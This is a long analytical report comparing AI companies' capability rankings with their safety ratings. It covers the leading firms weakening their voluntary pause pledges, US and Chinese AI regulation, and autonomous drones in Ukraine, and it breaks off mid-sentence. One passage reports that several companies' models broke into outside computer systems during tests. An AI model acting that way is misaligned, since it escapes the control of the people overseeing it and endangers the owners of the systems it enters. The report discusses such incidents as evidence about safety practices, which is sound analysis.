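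A good deal of evidence supports this. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons from its own people as well as from foreign governments, which would have been much harder with a free press and an independent parliament. Statistical work on war and alliances also found worse records among non-democracies in several respects. The five states that left the landmine ban were all democracies weaker than Russia, and they followed the treaty's exit procedure. If weakness made states cheat in secret, some of them might have kept hidden stocks of mines instead of leaving.

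But Koch and colleagues studied only cases of violation, in Germany after 1919, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, so they cannot compare how often each type of government cheats. Germany also fits badly because it was a democracy until 1933, under the Weimar Republic, though they blame Weimar's violations on the imposed treaty. They also suggest that differences in how much each side cared about the outcome "may be the most critical determinants of noncompliance", which would make the type of government a secondary cause.

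Other democracies have also broken their promises, as the United States did with its overweight aircraft carriers in the 1920s. India used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. Scientists at a South Korean government institute secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. South Korea's agreement with international inspectors required it to report this, but it did not do so until 2004. None of these breaches was on the Soviet scale. Dictatorships have kept some demanding agreements, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty.

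Democracies may also look more compliant because of which agreements they join. According to Peace Research Center Prague, a separate study by Risse found that democracies supported limits on conventional weapons whoever proposed them, but supported nuclear limits only when other democracies led the effort. A government that mainly backs nuclear agreements designed by fellow democracies will be less tempted to break them.

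Type of government and rank are hard to separate in this period because the strongest state has always been a democracy and its main rivals have not. The landmine withdrawals help a little because they show weak democracies leaving by the same lawful route as a strong one. This suggests that type of government has more to do with how a state abandons a limit than with whether it does. Weimar Germany is the main case against even this narrower claim, but unlike the five states on Russia's border, it was evading a treaty that gave it no right to leave.

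## Whether trailing AI companies have weaker safety practices

AI companies write most of their own safety rules, so a company that wants to escape one can usually publish a new version instead of breaking it or announcing a withdrawal. In late 2026, the companies with the most capable models generally had better safety ratings than those behind them, which fits the common argument that laggards abandon safety restraints more than leaders do. But the leaders had also promised more, and all of them had weakened some of those promises.

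### Which companies were ahead

In mid-November 2026 Anthropic had the most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's index is a weighted average of nine tests, with office work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter. Google's best model scored 60, about two points less than OpenAI's. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

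A fuller ranking from early September by Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and is listed in the index as SpaceXAI. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese.) A few days later, Artificial Analysis gave 40 points to the best model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 36 to DeepSeek's.

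Companies' rankings change quickly. Early in 2026 Google led the index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By September it had fallen behind six other companies, and by November it was third. Some of these changes are due to release dates, because a company with a strong model still in testing looks like a laggard until it releases the model.

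### How two organisations rate safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, with no set weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

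| Company | Overall score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | D− |
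| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | D− |

Companies control most of the evidence about their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it cannot check what companies say about themselves. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and publishing also helps a company in other areas, such as safety frameworks, where the institute grades the documents in which companies set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to them. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that call, so a company can score lower for disagreeing with the institute.

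Completing the institute's survey also counts as an indicator, and the answers give the experts more to assess. The five companies that returned it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but some of the gap between Z.ai and the companies below it could come from answering the survey itself. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba.

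SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only the published frameworks, judging how well a company identifies risks, sets measurable limits for them, plans to reduce them and decides who is responsible. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. This method rewards disclosure even more than the institute's does, because companies can earn credit only for precautions they describe, whether or not they take them.

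Agreement between the two ratings only weakly confirms either one, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it grades frameworks. The institute's own experts still decide the scores.

### How closely safety follows capability

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The correlation here was calculated for this report, not by Artificial Analysis or the institute. It uses the September capability ranking and leaves out Moonshot, which has no safety grade, and Mistral, which is not in that ranking.

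| Company | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With *n* companies, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76.

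The more capable companies tended to have better safety ratings. The correlation is only just significant at the 5 percent level, which requires a coefficient above about 0.74 with eight companies.

The result depends heavily on the date of the ranking. If Google moves up to third, its place in November, and the others keep their September order, the coefficient rises to 0.93, even though no safety grade changed between the two months. If DeepSeek had also overtaken Z.ai and Alibaba by November, the coefficient would be 0.81.

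A year earlier there was almost no relationship, with a coefficient of about 0.1 across six companies. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's new Grok 4 first among public models for capability with 73 points, ahead of OpenAI and Google at 70, DeepSeek at 68 and Anthropic at 64, with Meta well behind. The Future of Life Institute's safety index that month ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI (which received a D), Meta and DeepSeek.

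The correlation is also much stronger for disclosure than for harm. For the information sharing grades alone, allowing for ties, the coefficient is 0.76 with the September order and 0.97 with the November one. For the current harms grades alone, it is 0.40 and 0.68, and neither is significant. The harms grades cover safety tests of the models themselves, the record of serious incidents, privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba both got better harms grades than Meta, though they were behind it in capability.

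The harms grades are also a rough measure. The Future of Life Institute describes the safety tests as a floor because they miss much of the real-world damage that models do. A company with more users also has more chances to cause an incident. Still, the harms grades measure safety more directly than a grade for publishing documents does, and they give less support to the claim that laggards are less safe.

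The eight companies are a small, selected group that leaves out companies much further behind. The institute chose them mainly because their models were near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also made sure America, Europe and Asia were represented, and kept DeepSeek even though it had dropped out of the top ten.

### What happened when companies changed places

A correlation at one moment cannot show whether falling behind makes a company less careful, because the company may have been careless from the start. A better test is to follow the same companies as their positions change, beginning with a promise that most of them made together.

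At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven of the nine graded companies pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta met the deadline. xAI published only a draft in time and took six months to publish the final version, which it had promised within three. Z.ai and Mistral still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the pledge and had no framework either.

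This evidence is useful because it covers every graded company that made the pledge, including those that kept it. The companies that broke it outright were well behind the frontier. But the three leaders had to change little to comply, since Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks in 2023 and Google published its first just before the summit. As with arms treaties, the same pledge required more change from some members than from others.

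xAI does not fit the idea that laggards are the careless ones. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, at the moment when that model led the capability ranking, and published one about six weeks later. Its grade then fell from a D in the winter of 2025 to an F in the summer of 2026, taking it from fourth place to seventh. It also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team. It also found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Yet xAI was not dropping out of the race in these months. In September it was the fourth most capable company in the world.

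xAI started in 2023, years after its main rivals, and it may have gone on behaving like a company that is catching up even when it was briefly in front. Its record is therefore compatible with the view that a late start makes a company hurry. It does not support the view that taking the lead makes a company slow down.

Google's best-known lapse also came as it moved ahead. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and the model immediately topped a popular leaderboard, but Google took about three weeks to publish the first safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. Both episodes seem to have resulted more from a close race than from being behind.

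Google's fall in September 2026 would be a cleaner test, because the company went from leading the index to trailing six others within months. But the institute had stopped collecting evidence three months earlier, so Google's C, the same grade as in the winter, does not reflect how it responded. When the next edition appears, it may be hard to separate the effect of the fall from that of the recovery.

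Meta fits the common argument better. It fell well behind in 2025 after a disappointing release, then spent heavily to catch up. As it recovered, its safety grade rose from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller framework that covers loss of control over AI, and it now pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Some of this improvement may have had nothing to do with its position in the race, because American and European legal deadlines that require companies to publish more were approaching. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from speaking against it, which undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblower policy.

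DeepSeek, by contrast, came close to the best American models with R1 in January 2025 but had no model in the top ten by April 2026. Its grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions. The drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek abandoned restraints, because it had no published framework to abandon. It did not return the survey, and the institute's recommendations for it concern things it has never done and mention no safeguard it removed. The summer edition also added a new expert and two indicators, on incidents and military use, so a grade could fall slightly without any change in conduct.

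OpenAI's grade also fell, from C+ to C, although it was among the leaders throughout. Of the four companies whose grades fell, only DeepSeek was clearly in a worse competitive position by the end of the period the evidence covers.

### How the leaders loosened their own rules

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger limits. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies have the best safety grades and include the three that led in capability in November. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

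Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

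Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, removed the general promise to stop. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has committed to regular risk reports and outside review. *Time* magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would therefore slow down for safety when ahead but has not promised to do so when behind, so its policy matches the behaviour that the common argument predicts. The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead, which is easy to dispute when three companies are within a few points of each other.

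OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. The same revision removed mass persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tests for under the framework, and OpenAI now addresses it through its rules for users. The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities.

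Google has stated in its framework since February 2025 that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had much the same effect, because its limit covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that offered nothing beyond what others had already released would not reach that limit, and a trailing company can nearly always say that of its models.

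All these exceptions are forms of reciprocity, and they apply to leaders and laggards alike. In practice, though, a careless company can trigger OpenAI's exception only if it is close behind, because a company far behind has no system dangerous enough. The laggard then affects how careful the leader is, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, without causing a disaster itself.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept some limits and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

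Leaders also held back some of their most capable models. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them. No laggard faced this sacrifice, because none had such a model to hold back. The government was partly responsible for later limits. The US Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government had asked it to.

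In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But every proposal required companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to stop first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the expert panel, says in comments published by the Future of Life Institute that companies once committed to releasing systems only with adequate safeguards but are now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

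Even after these retreats, the leaders showed more restraint than the laggards. Anthropic's revised framework earned a B−, compared with an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The leaders gave up more restraint than the laggards did, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no framework that they could weaken.

### Resignations and test incidents

The leading companies have drawn sharp criticism from their own staff. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with public warnings. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent but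 judged the company's current models to be low-risk.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). That month Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged people who care about safety to leave the leading companies.

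Robinson's complaint gives reason to distrust ratings that depend on company documents, since he had been in charge of producing such documents at a company with one of the better grades. But resignations are a poor way to compare leaders with laggards. Only a company that employs safety researchers can lose them, and newspapers pay more attention when the company is famous. xAI has no visible safety team, so it would tend to have fewer public resignations of this kind.

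Accident counts have the same defect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported in 2026 that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests. Each company's count depends on how many such tests it ran, how good its models were at breaking in, and how hard it looked for incidents afterwards. A company that ran no tests or never checked the records would have nothing to report. The incidents do show that leading companies with good ratings still had serious failures.

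### Other reasons why leaders might score better

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and the company has had the highest grade in every edition of the institute's index. That includes July 2025, when it was behind xAI, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in capability. Its purpose and the staff drawn to that purpose explain its high grade better than its place in the race does. OpenAI and DeepMind also began with stated concerns about the dangers of AI. All three started early, so they had time to build strong models and develop safety teams. That shared history could produce a correlation between capability and safety even if being behind had no effect on any company's safety practices.

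A lack of money could produce the same pattern. Companies have to pay for computing power, and also for outside testers and controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Z.ai have less to spend on both computing power and safety testing. But Meta is far more profitable than Anthropic or OpenAI, and xAI has had enough money to build some of the world's largest data centres, so the low grades of Meta and xAI must partly reflect their priorities.

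Another difference is that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of many of their models. People who download a model can train its safeguards away, and the institute marks companies down for failing to prevent this. The best models with published weights were 26 points behind the leader in October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Open release therefore goes with both weaker protection and lower capability. Being behind may also affect safety by encouraging open release, because a company whose best model would attract few paying customers gives up less income by publishing it and can win users and influence in return.

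National law also matters, although it does not explain the whole pattern. Chinese developers deal with their regulators under different rules and publish less. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to keep them from judging these companies by American habits alone. Even so, the experts attributed the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to regulation and gave the companies little credit for initiative. Mistral came last despite working under the European Union's demanding AI law.

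Comparing only the five American companies removes most of the difference in national law. If Google is ranked where it stood in November and xAI stays behind Meta, the five companies rank in the same order on capability as on safety, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. With the September order, the rank correlation is only 0.7, which is not significant with so few companies.

Trailing companies may also have weaker safety practices partly because their models are less dangerous. Tests for dangerous abilities matter most when a model might have them, and the leaders reach that point first. In October the best models that DeepSeek and Z.ai had released scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Testing them as elaborately as Mythos would probably have revealed less to worry about. A laggard can therefore have worse practices than the leader without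 running a greater risk, but only until it catches up. If it still has no safety framework or team by then, it will have to build them while racing a close rival.

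## Restraint by the United States and China in AI

The records of the United States and China do not fit well with the idea that laggards drop restraints first. China's AI companies are months behind the American leaders in models and much further behind in computing power, so if the idea were right, China should regulate its developers less than the United States does and resist limits on the technology. But China has more binding national rules. The United States does more testing for dangerous abilities, and both governments have loosened their rules to help their companies compete.

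### How far behind China is

China's biggest shortage is computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to a November 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The gap between the two countries is smaller. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips it makes itself.

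Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Chinese companies lead in models with published weights, and judging by how far the best of these still trailed in October, the gap does not seem to have closed since January.

China may also be losing ground in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI forecasts that by then Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of roughly 100 times.

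This gap exists partly because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Smugglers have weakened the restrictions. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Like the German companies that evaded the Versailles limits, a laggard's firms are getting round terms that a rival imposed, but this is little evidence of how carefully they use the chips.

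China leads in some other areas that matter for AI. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run some popular models and have begun to train others. The chips' specifications are catching up with those of Western chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that their software is unstable and badly documented, so Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

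### What each government requires of developers

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | No general AI law; export controls on particular models | Security assessment and registration for many public AI services; labels on AI-made content |
| State rules | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | |
| Safety standards | Voluntary | A national standard, mostly about content; voluntary guidance on loss of control |
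| Testing | Federal agencies test models by agreement with companies | Companies test their own models before regulators decide on registration |
| Military use | A Defense Department directive on human judgement | No published equivalent |

China's rules are more binding, but they mainly concern the content that products show the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The national standard that companies use to prepare for this lists 31 risks, most involving political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or privacy. The 2023 rules do not cover research or systems used only internally. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model without registering it, even if the model could help build a weapon. A September 2025 framework discusses weapons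 and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he brought back a voluntary version of this review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The new order directs agencies to develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. The administration discussed the resulting framework with the leading companies in August but did not publish it, according to Nolan's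 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

The US government can still act forcefully without an AI law. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable, a step that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, calls unprecedented. Chinese companies have faced nothing comparable at home, but they have had no model as good as Fable at breaking into computer systems.

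Both countries have bodies that study dangerous AI abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models with their developers' agreement. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutes with no power to stop a release. China's internet regulator does have that power, but its tests are mostly about content. The United States, the leader, therefore tests more for the risks that worry people most about a race, while China, the laggard, has more regulation of AI services offered to the public in general.

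### When each government loosened its rules

As with companies, changes over time are a better test than a comparison at one moment. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China published a draft of its rules on generative AI. The draft required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version in July dropped the three-month deadline, required only that companies take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research. Chinese companies were then well behind, and their government wanted them to catch up, so the change fits the idea that laggards loosen restraints.

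The United States loosened its rules while it was ahead, and Trump's officials justified this by the need to stay ahead. A December 2025 order against state AI laws stated that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version of the argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". But the Republican Party had promised before the 2024 election to repeal Biden's AI order, so party politics may explain the repeal better than competition with China does.

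American policy became stricter again in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to a new class of American models, beginning with Mythos, that were very good at finding security flaws. The United States, as the leader, was the first to encounter this danger and react to it.

China may soon tighten its rules as well. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training as well as public release. So far this is only a plan, and the government has delayed such plans before. A general AI law was on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The United States is no further along. The White House (2026) has proposed a national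 policy framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it by July.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest American restraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No foreign government or company signed the accord. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term on the same day.

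The accord asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

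The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The text says these steps could become law later, but it contains no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the text "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Like the Seoul pledge, the accord requires more of some signatories than others, probably far more of xAI than of Anthropic. xAI signed anyway, which shows that a company with weak safety practices will accept a demanding promise, at least when nobody can enforce it.

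The accord also puts no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan applies the model of three racing laboratories to it, assuming a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, because the laboratories would also put more into making their models more capable. If a common rule also limited the speed of that research, the risk would fall to about 4 percent. These figures depend on the starting assumption, and the model does not cover how well the audits work. But the accord fails to slow the race for a reason that does not depend on these figures, which is that each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

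### What the two countries have agreed with each other

The firmest agreement between the two governments is that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China followed the example of the United States, the leader in AI, after two years.

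Neither country had to give up much, because neither was known to be planning to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons. The promise may still be a bigger concession for China. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure it could retaliate. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear that a first strike would destroy its weapons or kill its leaders, and so more reason to want such a system. China accepted the principle anyway, but the agreement includes no way to check compliance.

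Trump and Xi have gone further in 2026, but much of what they agreed is known only from remarks. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

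The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China's official account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more specific, claiming the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

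Neither country has accepted detailed limits on military AI. The American directive, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans no type of weapon, and the Defense Department can change it without asking Congress. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it counts only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban would cover hardly any. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries endorsed at a conference in Spain.

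### Would a gamble pay for China?

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and close enough to win by taking a risk. China seems to meet the second condition, since its AI models are only a few months behind those of the United States. But the danger depends on how much closer China would get by cutting corners, which is probably not much.

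Gan assumes that a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power to improve its models and 5 percent for safety. By a rough calculation, moving all of the safety computing to capability research would give that research a tenth more computing power and speed up progress by about 5 percent. By the same formula, the ninefold American advantage in computing power that Parrack estimates would make progress three times as fast. Skipping safety research therefore cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. Skipping tests before release might save weeks or months, which matters more when the gap is also measured in months, but it would not speed up the research itself.

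Some people in Chinese companies seem to agree that their chances are poor. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Suppose a gamble gave China that 20 percent chance of victory, but also a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would hurt it ten times as much as victory would help. China would then gain by gambling only if it thought an American victory would hurt it at least about three times as much as its own would help.

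Much therefore depends on hostility, which is hard to measure. The two governments distrust each other, and American officials talk openly of dominance, which gives China reason to fear an American victory. But the two countries also hold summits and trade on a large scale. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Chinese leaders either do not expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage or do not think they could win. Either belief would weaken the case for a gamble, but evidence of an imminent American breakthrough could change both.

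A laggard also has a reason to want restraint. If China cannot win the race, a rule that slows the leader helps it more than a small increase in its own speed. China's diplomacy is consistent with this: it signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, and that July it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year after Paris, at a summit in India, the American delegation announced its "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

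A country gives up little, though, by supporting limits that would mostly bind someone else. A ceiling on the most capable models would stop American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. A freeze on each country's computing power would instead preserve the American lead. China has refused talks on limiting its nuclear weapons, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger, which suggests that it would reject such a freeze. Whether China accepted inspections of its own data centres would be a better test of its intentions.

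Both motives can operate at once. China could call for limits abroad while its companies skip tests at home, and the companies' poor safety ratings make that plausible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the laggard races while the leader waits.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine shows how military pressure can loosen human control over weapons. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so the restraint here is the usual practice of having a person choose each target and guide the weapon to it. Ukraine is the weaker state, with fewer soldiers and less money, and has been slowly losing territory.

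The Ukrainian and Russian armies both use huge numbers of small explosive drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives. One solution is software that steers the drone at the end of its flight, following a target the pilot has picked on the screen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack if, for example, a civilian appears.

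On the public record, Ukraine was first to take the much larger step to drones that find and choose their own targets. In October 2023, Hambling reported in *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had carried out a small number of attacks with no human operator. The clearest evidence about Russia came in June 2025, when Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself.

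That order of events is weak evidence that the weaker side gave up human control first. Saker had a product to sell, and Bondar found in 2025 that people still made the decision to attack and that full autonomy was not yet in use on the battlefield. Russian manufacturers had advertised drones that could recognise targets before the 2022 invasion, and Russia's press is less free to reveal how its army uses them. Ukraine was also arguably ahead in software for small drones, so it may have moved first because it was able to, as Germany did with gas in 1915, rather than because it was weaker.

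Jamming doesn't always lead to more autonomy. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long. Nobody can jam the signal in the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until the drone hits. Russia, the stronger side, used this method widely before Ukraine did. It probably chose fibre because it worked and not out of concern for human control, since it was one of only three states to vote against a December 2024 United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, on which Ukraine abstained.

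A promise of human involvement may do little to restrict armies. A pilot who picks a target and then loses contact with the drone has been involved in the decision, so an army could use many such drones and still keep to the principle Bessent described.

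## What the military record can and cannot show about AI

Drones are weapons, so the history of arms and war applies to them fairly directly. It is harder to apply to a company deciding how long to test a chatbot. Using that history to argue for a wider lead in AI takes four steps:

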